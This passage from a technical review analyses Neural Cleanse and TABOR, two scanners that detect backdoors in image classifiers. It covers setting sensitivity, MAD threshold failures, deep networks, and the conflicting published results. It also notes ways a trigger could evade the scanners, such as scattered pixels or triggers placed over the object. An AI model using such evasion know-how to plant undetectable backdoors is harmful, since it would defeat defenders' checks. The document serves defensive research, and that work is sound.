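Adding the same amount to every norm, or multiplying every norm by the same factor, leaves the anomaly index unchanged. A setting therefore matters only if it affects some labels more than others. The table lists the main choices and their likely effects, which are inferred from how the search works, not measured.

| Choice | How it can change the result | What changes |
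|---|---|---|
| Starting λ | If it is too low, a search may run out of steps before the mask has shrunk. If it is too high, the patch may stop working and need time to recover. | Norms and MAD |
| Multiplier for λ | A large multiplier can overshoot the strongest penalty that the patch survives, leaving a larger mask. | Norms and MAD |
| Required success rate | A lower rate lets the patch ignore the most difficult images, which probably shrinks clean norms most. | Norms and MAD |
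| Learning rate | If it is too high, the mask jumps around. If it is too low, the search ends unfinished. | Norms and MAD |
| Maximum steps | Labels that converge slowly keep masks that are too large. | Norms, and the MAD if clean labels are slow |
| Starting mask | Searches from different starts can end at different patches. | Single norms, and sometimes the MAD |
| Number of clean samples | With fewer images, a smaller patch may be enough, mainly for clean labels. | Norms and MAD |
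| Source of clean samples | Images that the model classifies with more confidence may need a larger patch. | Norms and MAD |
| Threshold for the index | It decides which labels count as outliers. | Neither |

The starting λ matters most when the number of steps is small. If it is ten times too low, the search has to multiply it by 1.5 about six extra times, which takes 60 steps in the official code and 30 in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox port.

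### How one bad search can flip the verdict

A search that converges badly is especially likely to change the verdict on a model with few labels. The norms below are invented for models with five labels, like those in the first TrojAI round. In the backdoored model, the target label's norm is 20.

| Model and search | Norms | Median | MAD × 1.4826 | Index of smallest norm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
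| Backdoored, all searches converge | 20, 50, 60, 66, 75 | 60 | 14.8 | 2.70 | backdoored |
| Backdoored, one clean label returns 95 instead of 60 | 20, 50, 66, 75, 95 | 66 | 23.7 | 1.94 | clean |
| Backdoored, the target returns 45 instead of 20 | 45, 50, 60, 66, 75 | 60 | 14.8 | 1.01 | clean |
| Clean, all searches converge | 38, 48, 60, 64, 70 | 60 | 14.8 | 1.48 | clean |
| Clean, one label returns 66 instead of 48 | 38, 60, 64, 66, 70 | 64 | 5.9 | 4.38 | backdoored |

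In the second row, the search still finds the target's trigger, but a failed search on a clean label raises the MAD enough that the target is no longer flagged. In the last row, a failed search leaves four of the labels with unusually similar norms. The MAD falls from 10 to 4, and the label at 38 becomes a false alarm although its norm has not changed.

The MAD is robust to extreme values, but less so when a value near the middle crosses the median. In a model with many labels, the norms around the median are usually closer together, so one bad search has less effect.

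### Evidence on clean images and random starts

Wang and colleagues say that the required success rate had little effect on detection, but they give no figures. They give more evidence on the choice of clean images. In an appendix, they repeated the scans of all six backdoored models and their clean counterparts with half of the test images. The backdoored models again had anomaly indices above 3, and the clean ones had indices below 2.

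The search used half of the test set, which is a small sample for some of these models. PubFig has 650 test images, so the search used 325, or five per label. The VGG Face test set was a random selection of 10,000 images, so half of it is about two per label. These low counts matter less because a search for one target label pools images from all the others, and even the smallest pool had about 320 images.

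Much smaller samples should make detection harder. As in the search by class pairs, the smallest patch that works for some of the images cannot be larger than the smallest patch that works for all of them. A clean label's patch may become much smaller, since it has to overcome the features of only a few images, but the target label's patch has less room to shrink because the trigger already works on almost every image. The difference in patch size between the target and clean labels therefore tends to narrow. With fewer than 100 images, a 99% success rate also requires the patch to work on every image, so a single mislabelled or unusual image can make the patch larger.

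*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* tested its own scanner, which searches each pair of CIFAR-10 classes for a faint pattern, with 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 clean images per class. Accuracy exceeded 80% with 10 images and levelled off above 25. These results do not transfer directly to Neural Cleanse, because each of its searches uses images from all nine other classes, or about 90 images at 10 per class.

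There is less evidence on random starts. In their GTSRB tests with larger triggers and with several infected labels, Wang and colleagues averaged the anomaly index over 10 rounds but plotted the norms from only one. They do not report how much the index varied between rounds, so an average of 2.5 could mean that every round detected the backdoor, or that half the rounds gave 1.5 and missed it.

Neural Cleanse reports a full and a shortened scan of YouTube Face that gave almost the same index for the target label but flagged different numbers of clean labels. This suggests that verdicts on clean labels near the cut-off can change even when the verdict on a strong backdoor is stable.

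### Different settings under the same name

Researchers often reimplement Neural Cleanse to test a new attack, and their versions can differ considerably from the original. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) ran 300 iterations per label with λ fixed at 0.02, and *DF-LoGiT* (2026) ran the same number with λ fixed at 0.01. The original method adjusts λ for each label, and without this adjustment the searches can end at different success rates, which makes their norms harder to compare.

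A fixed λ can also make a clean label look backdoored. Suppose the cross-entropy for a label is 10 without a patch, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. With a λ of 0.01, a patch with a norm above 1,000, or 2% of the area of a 224 × 224 image, adds more to the loss than it can remove. If the label needs a larger patch, the optimizer can reach a lower loss by shrinking the mask to almost nothing, and the outlier test may then flag the label because its norm is so small. A user can catch this error by checking the success rate of every recovered trigger.

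This calculation assumes that λ multiplies the sum of the mask values, as in the 2019 formula. If the code uses their average instead, the penalty is about 50,000 times weaker and barely limits the size of the mask. Reproducing a test therefore requires knowing both the value of λ and how the code computes the norm.

*Poison-then-Hide* adds a penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values. It also stops a search once the model's average confidence in the label reaches 99%, which can happen before the optimizer has finished shrinking the patch.

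*DF-LoGiT* saved time on ImageNet by scanning 100 of the 1,000 labels, always including the true target. A defender who picked 100 labels at random would miss the target 90% of the time. The scan returned masks covering much of the image for arbitrary labels, so ranking labels by mask size no longer worked. The paper attributes this to its attack, which requires several trigger elements to appear together. A penalty that is too weak could also produce large masks, making the attack look stealthier than it is. Testing other values of the penalty weight λ would have made the paper's explanation more convincing.

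*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) calls Neural Cleanse unstable and concludes that it needs careful tuning for the dataset, the model and the shape, size and pattern of the trigger. A researcher who planted the backdoor can tune it this way, but a defender does not know the trigger and cannot tell which settings give the right answer. TABOR adjusts the weights of its penalties automatically.

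### The network under test

In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) looked for failures that do not require an attacker to adapt to the defence. Their two cases for Neural Cleanse are deep networks and two-class models, whose anomaly index is always 0.67.

One study used triggers that Neural Cleanse should be able to detect: a white square on CIFAR-10 and a white triangle on GTSRB, each covering 3.5% of the image and effective on every class. For each dataset, the researchers trained one clean and one backdoored model with each of four network designs. Every backdoor succeeded more than 99% of the time, and each backdoored model's accuracy on clean images was within 0.55 percentage points of its clean counterpart's. The researchers based their scans on the official code.

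| Network | Layers | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 19 | 39.0 million | both correct | both flagged |
| ResNet101 | 101 | 42.5 million | both passed as clean | both flagged |
| Inceptionv4 | 150 | 41.2 million | both passed as clean | both passed as clean |
| ResNeXt152 | 152 | 33.2 million | both passed as clean | both passed as clean |

Neural Cleanse classified 9 of the 16 models correctly, about as many as random guessing would. It detected three of the eight backdoors, but in two of those three cases it also flagged the clean counterpart. The anomaly indices of the clean and backdoored models were closer together in deeper networks.

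Chance is enough to explain the two false alarms, because clean GTSRB models would often have a label above the threshold even if norms were normally distributed. The five missed backdoors are more informative, because all were in networks with at least 101 layers. Qiu and colleagues describe these networks as deeper and with more parameters, but ResNeXt152 has the fewest parameters of the four, so depth fits the results better than parameter count.

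Deep networks may extract more abstract features, which would make the trigger harder to reconstruct. The recovered patches increasingly resembled objects of the target class instead of the planted trigger. *Pick your Poison* (2023), which proposes a calibrated version of the search, reports a similar result on CIFAR-10, where the patch for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane. It also reports patches with high success rates for every class, including those without a backdoor.

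Qiu and colleagues tested only one model of each kind, so they cannot separate the effect of depth from that of the particular training run, or from that of settings that suit shallow networks better. Scanning several copies of each network with several settings would show which matters most. Even so, the results are a serious warning against applying the official code to a modern network without first testing it on models known to be clean or backdoored.

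Reese and colleagues reached a different conclusion about network design in their analysis of the TrojAI programme. They report that the detectors' performance often varied little across well-known architectures and datasets, but was poor on newer architectures. The scanned model's number of training epochs (passes through the data), batch size and learning rate significantly affected detection, and accuracy tended to be lower for models with few classes. These findings do not contradict the results for Neural Cleanse, because they cover many kinds of detector, which the competing teams could develop on reference models.

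The share of training images that the attacker poisons, which a defender cannot see, can also change the verdict. Qiu and colleagues tested ABS, a scanner that stimulates individual neurons and tries to reconstruct a trigger from the suspicious ones. When 11% of the training images were poisoned, ABS missed backdoors with success rates above 99% and gave those models scores close to those of clean ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a higher share, such as 50%, concentrates the backdoor in a few neurons. Overall, they still rated Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three scanners they examined.

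### Varying the settings of TrojAI detectors

Reese and colleagues describe a direct test of how a scanner's settings affect its verdicts. The test includes no trigger-inversion scanner for image classifiers, so it offers only indirect evidence about Neural Cleanse. The main experiment used two of the most accurate backdoor detectors from a competition on object detection, in which a model must locate objects as well as name them. Both use gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and must be trained on example models.

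The evaluators first tried two standard sensitivity analyses, Sobol and FAST, which estimate how much of the variation in a detector's output is due to each setting. Both often needed too many runs to be practical. The evaluators then varied one setting at a time, trying 128 values within the range suggested by the detector's developers and keeping the other settings at their recommended values. After each change, they retrained the detector and ran it on 119 models, which gave 15,232 verdicts per setting. They called a value "flipping" for a model if it led to the wrong verdict.

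| Setting varied | Wrong verdicts, ICSI-2 | Wrong verdicts, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of features | 20.6% | not varied |
| Learning rate | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Number of trees | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Maximum tree depth | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Minimum samples to split a branch | 1.4% | not varied |
| Minimum samples per leaf | 1.0% | not varied |
| Noise scale | not applicable | 6.7% |
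| Number of noise samples | not applicable | 6.7% |

By the evaluators' counts, the share of wrong verdicts for ICSI-2 ranged from 1% to 21% depending on which setting they varied, even though every value was within the suggested range. The two minimum-sample settings caused errors only in a distinct part of their range, which a user could avoid. For most of the other settings, values that caused errors overlapped with values that didn't, so a value that worked on one model could fail on another.

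The last two rows show why a count of errors alone can mislead. Each setting produced 1,024 wrong verdicts, which is 8 × 128. The detector probably misjudged the same eight models at every value, which would mean that neither setting made any difference. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers was sensitive mainly to the learning rate.

A smaller experiment tested another detector, for models that classify PDF files. The detector's score tended to vary more with its setting on models that it judged less accurately. If the same holds for Neural Cleanse, a verdict that changes with small adjustments to the settings deserves less trust. The evaluators recommend extending the tests to other competitions, including those on image classification.

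### Repeated runs and calibrated thresholds

A careful user would publish the settings, the norm and success rate of every recovered trigger, and the index from each of several random starts. Picking the run with the highest index would make false alarms more likely. If a single run had a 20% chance of flagging a clean model and the runs were independent, ten runs would flag it at least once 89% of the time. It is better to keep the smallest working mask for each label across runs and calculate the index once, because a search that gets stuck returns a mask that is too large, and another run can find a smaller one.

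The time needed to repeat a scan depends on the number of labels. One scan of the official GTSRB example takes about 10 minutes, so ten take less than two hours. Ten full scans of YouTube Face would take 52 hours at the speed Wang and colleagues measured, and ten scans of a Trojan Attack model could take 170 days.

Repeating the search does not show whether 2 is the right threshold for the model. That threshold caused false alarms on Tian and colleagues' clean models, so they instead reported the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. AUC makes it easy to compare scanners without a threshold, but a user judging a single model still has to choose a threshold. When Tian and colleagues limited false alarms to 10%, the detection rate was zero in 9 of their 36 attack settings.

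The user can instead scan known clean models and set the threshold at the highest index among them. If the new model, when clean, is comparable to $n$ such references, its chance of exceeding them all is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

For a false-alarm rate of 5%, this requires 19 clean models. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) trained 18 clean models for each combination of dataset and architecture to evaluate its detector, varying the random seeds, learning rates and batch sizes. Qiu and colleagues needed about an hour to train one ResNet50 fully, so training 19 would take most of a day before any scanning.

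The reference models also have to resemble the model under test. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) used clean reference models to set the threshold for a detector that examines weight changes. Two of six other clean models exceeded the threshold by 5 to 6% because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms.

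Qiu and colleagues found a more serious mismatch in MNTD, a scanner that learns to recognize backdoors from thousands of small example models. When they set its threshold using the models it had been trained on, it classified about 50% of the test models correctly. The training and test models differed in training time and amount of data. A buyer often does not know these details about a vendor's model, so cannot easily match them. Qiu and colleagues also point out that a user with the computing power and expertise to prepare MNTD would do better to train their own classifier.

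## TABOR: penalties for scattered, oversized and misplaced triggers

With TABOR, Guo and colleagues changed the search, because a better threshold does not help if the search returns the wrong patch. They penalized features they had seen in wrongly recovered triggers, and replaced the mask's norm with a score that combines five measurements. They report that TABOR found the target label in every backdoored model they tested, while Neural Cleanse missed most of those trained on traffic signs or ImageNet photographs. The poor results for Neural Cleanse conflict with those Wang and colleagues reported.

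### Faults in the recovered triggers

Guo and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign classifier, searched for a trigger for every label, and examined the patches. They describe four faults:

- Some patches consisted of pixels scattered across the image.
- Some were very large, and these usually did not touch the planted trigger.
- Some were compact and of a plausible size but covered the traffic sign itself.
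- Some patches for the true target label covered the planted trigger but also included surplus pixels around it.

A patch with extra pixels still identifies the right label, so the detection is correct but the reconstruction is inaccurate. The other faults are more serious because they can cause false alarms in a clean model or point to the wrong label in a backdoored one. Pasting such patches onto clean images sometimes fooled the classifier, so TABOR regards them as natural backdoors and is meant to ignore them.

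The formula the TABOR paper gives for this search has no penalty on mask size. If the experiments used that formula, very large patches are unsurprising and are not evidence of a fault in Neural Cleanse, which does penalize mask size.

### One penalty for each fault

TABOR keeps the mask $m$ and pattern $\Delta$ of Neural Cleanse and blends them into an image $x$ in the same way, which gives the altered image $x'$. In the formulas below, $\odot$ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. To discourage large triggers, TABOR uses an elastic net, the sum of the L1 and L2 norms. It applies this to the mask and to $\Delta'=(1-m)\odot\Delta$, the part of the pattern that the mask hides:

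$$R_1=\lambda_1E(m)+\lambda_2E(\Delta'),\qquad E(v)=\|v\|_1+\|v\|_2$$

Where the mask is 0, the pattern has no effect on the image, so penalizing it there only removes unused colours. The penalty matters more for partly transparent pixels, where the optimizer can reduce it by making a bright pixel more opaque or darker. The penalty therefore counteracts a side effect of the L2 norm, which favours faint masks. For example, 36 opaque pixels have an elastic net of 42, while 72 half-transparent ones have about 40, although both have an L1 norm of 36.

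Scattered triggers have many places where a masked pixel borders an unmasked one. TABOR adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$s(m)=\sum_{i,j}(m_{i,j}-m_{i,j+1})^2+\sum_{i,j}(m_{i,j}-m_{i+1,j})^2$$

$$R_2=\lambda_3\,s(m)+\lambda_4\,s(\Delta')$$

For an opaque mask, $s(m)$ is the number of borders between masked and unmasked pixels. A 6 × 6 square in the middle of an image has 24 of them, while 36 isolated pixels have 144.

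The penalty for covering the main object uses the classifier itself. TABOR blacks out the masked area and checks whether the model still recognizes the image's true class $y$:

$$R_3=\lambda_5\,\ell\big(y,\,f((1-m)\odot x)\big)$$

This loss is small when the patch is in a corner and the sign remains visible, but large when the patch covers the sign and the model can't recognize it. The penalty should also make clean labels harder to reach, because a patch can no longer work by hiding the object.

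For surplus pixels, Guo and colleagues borrowed from explainable AI, which includes methods for finding the parts of an image that determine a model's prediction. One such method looks for the smallest region that is enough, on its own, to produce the same prediction. Applied to an image with a trigger, it should return the trigger. Let $m_1$ be the region to keep. The model then receives

$$x'\odot m_1=(1-m)\odot m_1\odot x+m\odot m_1\odot\Delta$$

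TABOR sets $m_1$ equal to $m$. If every mask value is 0 or 1, the image disappears from this expression and only $m\odot\Delta$ remains, which is the trigger on a black background. The penalty is the loss on the target label for this picture:

$$R_4=\lambda_6\,\ell\big(y_t,\,f(m\odot\Delta)\big)$$

The simplification is only approximate during the search, because the mask also takes values between 0 and 1. At a value of 0.5, a quarter of the original image's brightness would remain. Another weakness is that a picture of an object from the target class satisfies the penalty as well as a planted trigger does. A source-specific trigger may fail it, because the picture contains no object from the source class.

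The complete objective adds the four penalties to the original loss:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_i\Big[\ell\big(y_t,f(x_i')\big)+\lambda_5\,\ell\big(y_i,f((1-m)\odot x_i)\big)\Big]+\lambda_1E(m)+\lambda_2E(\Delta')+\lambda_3s(m)+\lambda_4s(\Delta')+\lambda_6\,\ell\big(y_t,f(m\odot\Delta)\big)$$

### Adjusting the six weights

TABOR adjusts its weights in much the same way as Neural Cleanse adjusts its single $\lambda$:

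1. Start with small weights, so that the penalties have little influence at first.
2. Run the search, add the recovered trigger to clean images, and measure how many of them the model misclassifies.
3. If this share reaches a threshold $\varphi$, multiply all six weights by a constant. Otherwise, divide them by the same constant.
4. Repeat until every penalty changes by less than a small amount $\epsilon$ from one round to the next.

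All the weights scale together, so their ratios stay as the user set them. Guo and colleagues chose the starting values by hand and used different ones for different datasets. In the table, their notation $1\times e^{-6}$ is interpreted as $10^{-6}$. LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild) is a collection of face photographs.

| Weight | What it penalizes | GTSRB | ImageNet and LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | Size of the mask | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ |
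| λ₂ | Pattern outside the mask | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| λ₃ | Scatter in the mask | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| λ₄ | Scatter in the hidden pattern | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |
| λ₅ | Covering the object | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| λ₆ | Failing to work alone | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |

The ratios between the weights could matter because the rule scales all the weights together. For example, an opaque 8 × 8 patch has an elastic net of 72, which adds only 0.00007 to the loss at the starting weight for GTSRB. Raising this to 0.07 requires multiplying every weight by 1,000. $\lambda_6$ is then 10, so the loss for the trigger on its own counts ten times as much as the loss for the trigger on real images.

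Guo and colleagues tested how sensitive TABOR is to the starting values of its weights, using a GTSRB model whose trigger was an 8 × 8 white square in the bottom right corner. They tried all 64 combinations of two values for each weight, one a hundred times the other. They report that the choice had almost no influence on detection, which suggests that the ratios between the weights do not have to be exact. But they tested only one model, with a trigger that TABOR recovers almost perfectly, so the test does not show whether one set of weights would work for both traffic signs and photographs.

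### A score that rewards compact triggers

Neural Cleanse compares labels by the norm of their masks. TABOR instead calculates a score for each label, in which low values are suspicious:

$$S=\log\frac{\|F\|_1}{d^2}+\log\frac{s(F)}{d(d-1)}-\log a_{\text{att}}-\log a_{\text{crop}}-\log a_{\text{exp}}$$

Here $d$ is the width of the image in pixels, and $F$ is 1 wherever $m\odot\Delta$ is above 0 and 0 elsewhere. The first two terms therefore measure the trigger's area and the length of its border. The other three use accuracies:

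- $a_{\text{att}}$ is the share of images that the model assigns to the target label when they carry the trigger.
- $a_{\text{crop}}$ is the share that it classifies correctly after TABOR blacks out the masked area.
- $a_{\text{exp}}$ is the share that it assigns to the target label when it receives only the trigger.

Two triggers with the same norm can have very different scores. The example below compares an opaque 6 × 6 square in the corner of a 32 × 32 image with 36 isolated opaque pixels. The three accuracies are 99%, 95% and 99% for the square, and 99%, 90% and 30% for the isolated pixels. These values are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

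| Quantity | Square in the corner | Isolated pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of the mask | 36 | 36 |
| Area term | −3.35 | −3.35 |
| Border term | −4.41 | −1.93 |
| Accuracy terms | +0.07 | +1.32 |
| Score | −7.69 | −3.96 |

TABOR then applies the same MAD test as Neural Cleanse. If the median score over all labels were −4.5 and the scaled MAD were 1, the square would have an anomaly index of 3.19 and TABOR would flag it. The isolated pixels score above the median, so TABOR would not flag them, whereas Neural Cleanse could not distinguish the two triggers.

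The score also depends on position. The square in the corner has 12 borders because two of its sides lie along the edge of the image. The same square in the middle has 24, which raises its score by 0.69 even if it covers nothing important.

Taking logarithms largely removes the upper limit on the anomaly index, because the logarithm of a very small area is a large negative number. It may also increase false flags. If the norms of clean labels follow the lognormal distribution described earlier, 0.14% of the norms fall below the cut-off, compared with 2.3% of their logarithms, which are normally distributed. On GTSRB, this would raise the expected number of false flags in a clean model from 0.06 to about 1.

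An implementation of the formula has to handle three special cases. If a smooth function keeps the mask's values between 0 and 1, they never reach exactly 0, so the user has to choose a cut-off for $F$. Black pixels have a colour value of 0, so they do not count towards the area, although Guo and colleagues used black squares as triggers on ImageNet. A mask that fills the whole image has no border, so its score is minus infinity, the most suspicious value possible.

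The new score does not fix problems caused by the MAD itself, such as its failure on two-class models and models in which every label is infected.

### Results on GTSRB and ImageNet

Guo and colleagues trained 20 backdoored models on GTSRB and 20 on a 50-class subset of ImageNet, plus one clean model for each dataset. Each backdoored model had a single target label. The triggers were squares in the top left or bottom right corner, or Firefox logos in the top right or bottom left. Each came in five sizes, from 6 × 6 to 14 × 14 pixels on GTSRB and from 20 × 20 to 100 × 100 on ImageNet.

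TABOR identified the target label in all 40 models and passed both clean models. Neural Cleanse had far more errors, as the symbols in the results of Guo and colleagues show:

| Neural Cleanse result | GTSRB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Target label found | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Only a wrong label flagged | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| No backdoor reported | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Clean model | flagged | passed |

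They measured the accuracy of the recovered triggers with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match. TABOR had the higher score in 37 of the 40 models, leaving aside one misprint. The table gives some examples, including two of the three exceptions.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse F1 | TABOR F1 | Neural Cleanse verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, 8 × 8 square, bottom right | 0.578 | 0.966 | missed |
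| GTSRB, 14 × 14 square, top left | 0.374 | 0.890 | missed |
| GTSRB, 8 × 8 logo, top right | 0.556 | 0.443 | wrong label |
| ImageNet, 60 × 60 square, top left | 0.080 | 0.963 | found |
| ImageNet, 100 × 100 square, bottom right | no overlap | 0.592 | missed |
| ImageNet, 20 × 20 logo, bottom left | 0.239 | 0.018 | missed |

A scanner can find the target label without recovering the trigger. TABOR identified the target label in the last model, although the patch it recovered barely overlapped the attacker's logo. It recovered square triggers much better than logos, with average F1 scores of 0.77 for squares and 0.50 for logos on GTSRB, and 0.64 and 0.21 on ImageNet.

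Guo and colleagues write that TABOR "typically" flags extra labels alongside the target in a model with one backdoor. They argue that this does little harm, because the true target is always among the flagged labels and repairing the others does not reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues defended Neural Cleanse in much the same way, and the argument has the same limitation here.

Guo and colleagues also tested one GTSRB model and one ImageNet model, each with two triggers that had different target labels. TABOR found both target labels in each model. On ImageNet, Neural Cleanse flagged only wrong labels. For GTSRB, the paper's text reports that Neural Cleanse failed to detect the backdoors, but a figure caption reports a detection with some false positives.

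### The conflict with the earlier Neural Cleanse results

Wang and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to detect white squares of up to 14 × 14 pixels in the bottom right corner of GTSRB images. Guo and colleagues put five sizes of white square, from 6 × 6 to 14 × 14 pixels, in the same corner, and Neural Cleanse missed all five. In later tests in *UMD*, Neural Cleanse detected 85% of backdoored GTSRB models with a single target.

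Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for the misses. Changing a trigger's size, shape or position may change how many adversarial patches the search encounters, making the planted trigger harder to find. The norm may also not separate planted triggers from accidental ones well. Both explanations are plausible, but they apply equally to the size test by Wang and colleagues, so they do not explain why the two evaluations disagree.

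The more likely explanation is that the search was less effective in the TABOR tests. For the 6 × 6 square in the bottom right corner, Neural Cleanse returned a mask with four times the norm of the attacker's trigger. For the 8 × 8 square in the same corner, the recovered norm was 64, the same as the trigger's. A mask of that size would look ordinary in the official GTSRB example, where the median norm is 64 and the cut-off is about 38. To detect squares of up to 14 × 14 pixels, Wang and colleagues must have recovered much smaller masks or had much larger norms for clean labels.

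The settings could be responsible. Guo and colleagues state that they used TABOR's rule for adjusting weights in both methods, which differs in detail from the one in the official Neural Cleanse code. They list settings for the main experiments only for TABOR. For Neural Cleanse, they list four weights between 10⁻¹ and 10⁻⁷ from the sensitivity test, and report that these made almost no difference to detection. That test used the 8 × 8 square that Neural Cleanse had missed in the main experiment, so the stable result may only mean that it missed the backdoor every time.

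TABOR's results on larger networks are also confusing. The tests planted the same 8 × 8 square in a deeper GTSRB network and a 40 × 40 logo in a ResNet trained on ImageNet. TABOR reports that Neural Cleanse detected both backdoors, but also that these results were consistent with those for the smaller networks, where Neural Cleanse had missed both.

In one result that does agree with the 2019 evaluation, both scanners detected a backdoor that Guo and colleagues had planted in a face-recognition model with the Trojan Attack.

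These experiments are good evidence that TABOR can recover square triggers accurately, but weak evidence about how often a well-run Neural Cleanse scan would miss them. Running the official Neural Cleanse code on the same 40 models would answer that question.

### A simpler search in the conference version

In the conference version, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a substantially different method under the same name. Its search keeps only the elastic net. The penalties for scattered pixels and for covering the object are gone, and a separate pruning step replaces the penalty for surplus pixels. The method works as follows:

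1. It recovers a mask $m$ and pattern $\Delta$ for each label, using the original loss and the elastic net.
2. It adds the trigger to clean images and searches for a smaller mask $\hat m$ that keeps just enough of each image for the model to output the target label.
3. It scores each label by how much of the mask the pruning removed and how well the trigger works:

$$S=\log\frac{\|m\|_1-\|\hat m\|_1}{d^2}-\log a_{\text{att}}$$

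The researchers expect a planted trigger to shrink little when pruned and an accidental one to shrink a lot. If the trigger always works, a mask on a 32 × 32 image scores −4.6 when its norm shrinks from 50 to 40, and −2.4 when its norm shrinks from 150 to 60. The score favours small triggers because a mask cannot lose more than its own norm, although the researchers write that it makes no assumption about the trigger's size.

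They tested this version on 20 backdoored models and one clean model from each of five datasets. To separate the effect of the score from that of the search, they also applied the new score to triggers that Neural Cleanse had recovered. The table shows in how many models each method found the target label.

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with new score | TABOR | TABOR models with extra labels |
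|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 19 | 20 | 0 |
| GTSRB | 5 | 11 | 20 | 5 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 15 | 20 | 4 |
| LFW | 16 | 19 | 20 | 0 |
| YouTube Face | 15 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| All | 54 | 82 | 100 | 11 |

Changing only the score raised the total from 54 to 82 models, which is more than half of TABOR's advantage. The different search accounts for the other 18. TABOR flagged extra labels in 11% of the models, although Guo and colleagues again describe this as happening "typically". TABOR raised no false alarms on the five clean models, but five are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

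The new experiments are less independent of the old ones than they appear. The average F1 scores for GTSRB, 0.447 for Neural Cleanse and 0.638 for TABOR, are exactly the averages of the 20 scores in the 2019 preprint, although the preprint describes a different TABOR search. The ImageNet averages, 0.110 and 0.424, also match if triggers with no overlap count as zero. The 0.110 average for Neural Cleanse includes the misprint mentioned above, an F1 score printed as 0.616 when the precision of 0.598 and recall of 0.033 give 0.06. Correcting it would lower the average to 0.082.

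At least the accuracy figures for these two datasets therefore seem to come from the original experiments, so it is unclear which version of TABOR produced the detection results. The results also differ for the clean ImageNet model, which Neural Cleanse passed in the preprint but flagged in the conference version.

Guo and colleagues also retrained the models to remove the backdoors. On GTSRB, the average attack success rate was still 75.5% after repair with Neural Cleanse's triggers, compared with 1.5% with TABOR's. Almost all of this difference comes from backdoors that Neural Cleanse missed, although Guo and colleagues attribute part of it to TABOR's more accurate triggers. Neural Cleanse failed to find the target in 15 of the 20 models, and if the attack kept its original success rate in those, they alone would account for 74.9 percentage points of the 75.5% average.

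On LFW, trigger quality seems to matter more. After repair with Neural Cleanse, the attack still succeeded 47.5% of the time on average, and the four missed models account for only 19 of those percentage points. In the other 16 models, the attack must still have succeeded about 35% of the time on average, compared with 8.6% after repair with TABOR.

The conference version of TABOR takes two to three times as long as Neural Cleanse to recover triggers. The researchers did not test how much each penalty contributes and left that for future work.

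### What TABOR assumes about the attacker and the defender

The preprint considers only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corners of an image. Guo and colleagues argue that a trigger in the middle might cover something important, such as the number on a speed-limit sign, and change how a person would read it. All 40 triggers in their main experiments were in corners. But the Post-it-sized stickers in the BadNets road-sign test were on the signs, and a person could still read them. TABOR would not necessarily miss such a trigger, since its penalty applies only if the classifier can no longer recognize the object, but it has not been fairly tested on one.

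An attacker who knows about the penalties can choose a trigger that violates them, for example by scattering its pixels or placing it over the object. In the conference version, Guo and colleagues admit that this could evade detection, but argue that people or a separate model inspecting the inputs could easily notice a trigger that is very large or covers the main object. This argument is less convincing for scattered pixels or a faint pattern over the whole image. Guo and colleagues suggest combining the Neural Cleanse search with their new score when these assumptions might fail.

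In the preprint, Guo and colleagues also assume that the defender can see only the model's output probabilities and not its weights. But their method uses Adam to follow the gradient of the loss, and calculating that gradient exactly requires the weights. A defender could estimate the gradient by changing one variable at a time, but a 224 × 224 colour image has about 200,000 mask and pattern values, so a single step would need about that many queries per image. As published, TABOR is therefore a white-box method. The conference version no longer makes the black-box claim.

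### An independent test with human participants

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether recovered triggers help people recognize what an attacker planted. They put 12 backdoors into one ImageNet network with 1,000 classes:

- Four had a small picture as their trigger, such as a smiley face or a strawberry, which could appear anywhere in the image.
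- Four responded to the style of the whole image, such as a jaguar pattern or wood grain.
- Four responded to an ordinary object in the scene, such as a fork or a donut.

The researchers first reproduced TABOR's original results for small triggers, then adjusted its settings for the new triggers. For the style triggers, they let the mask cover the entire image. They ran TABOR and eight other methods 100 times for each backdoor and kept the 10 images with the lowest loss. For each method, 100 people looked at these images and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

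TABOR was among the worst of the nine methods, and Casper and colleagues found no compelling evidence that it had succeeded. Even with the best methods, people chose correctly no more than half the time, and no method worked for the style triggers.

Unlike the test by Guo and colleagues, this one did not measure whether TABOR's score would flag the target labels, because Casper and colleagues already knew which labels were targets. TABOR was also designed for triggers confined to one part of the image, which excludes the four style triggers. The four small pictures are the closest match to the original ImageNet experiments, because they measured 64 × 64 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, within the range of sizes that Guo and colleagues tested. However, Casper and colleagues had varied the pictures' colours, added noise and blurred the edges, which probably made them harder to reconstruct than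 a plain square.

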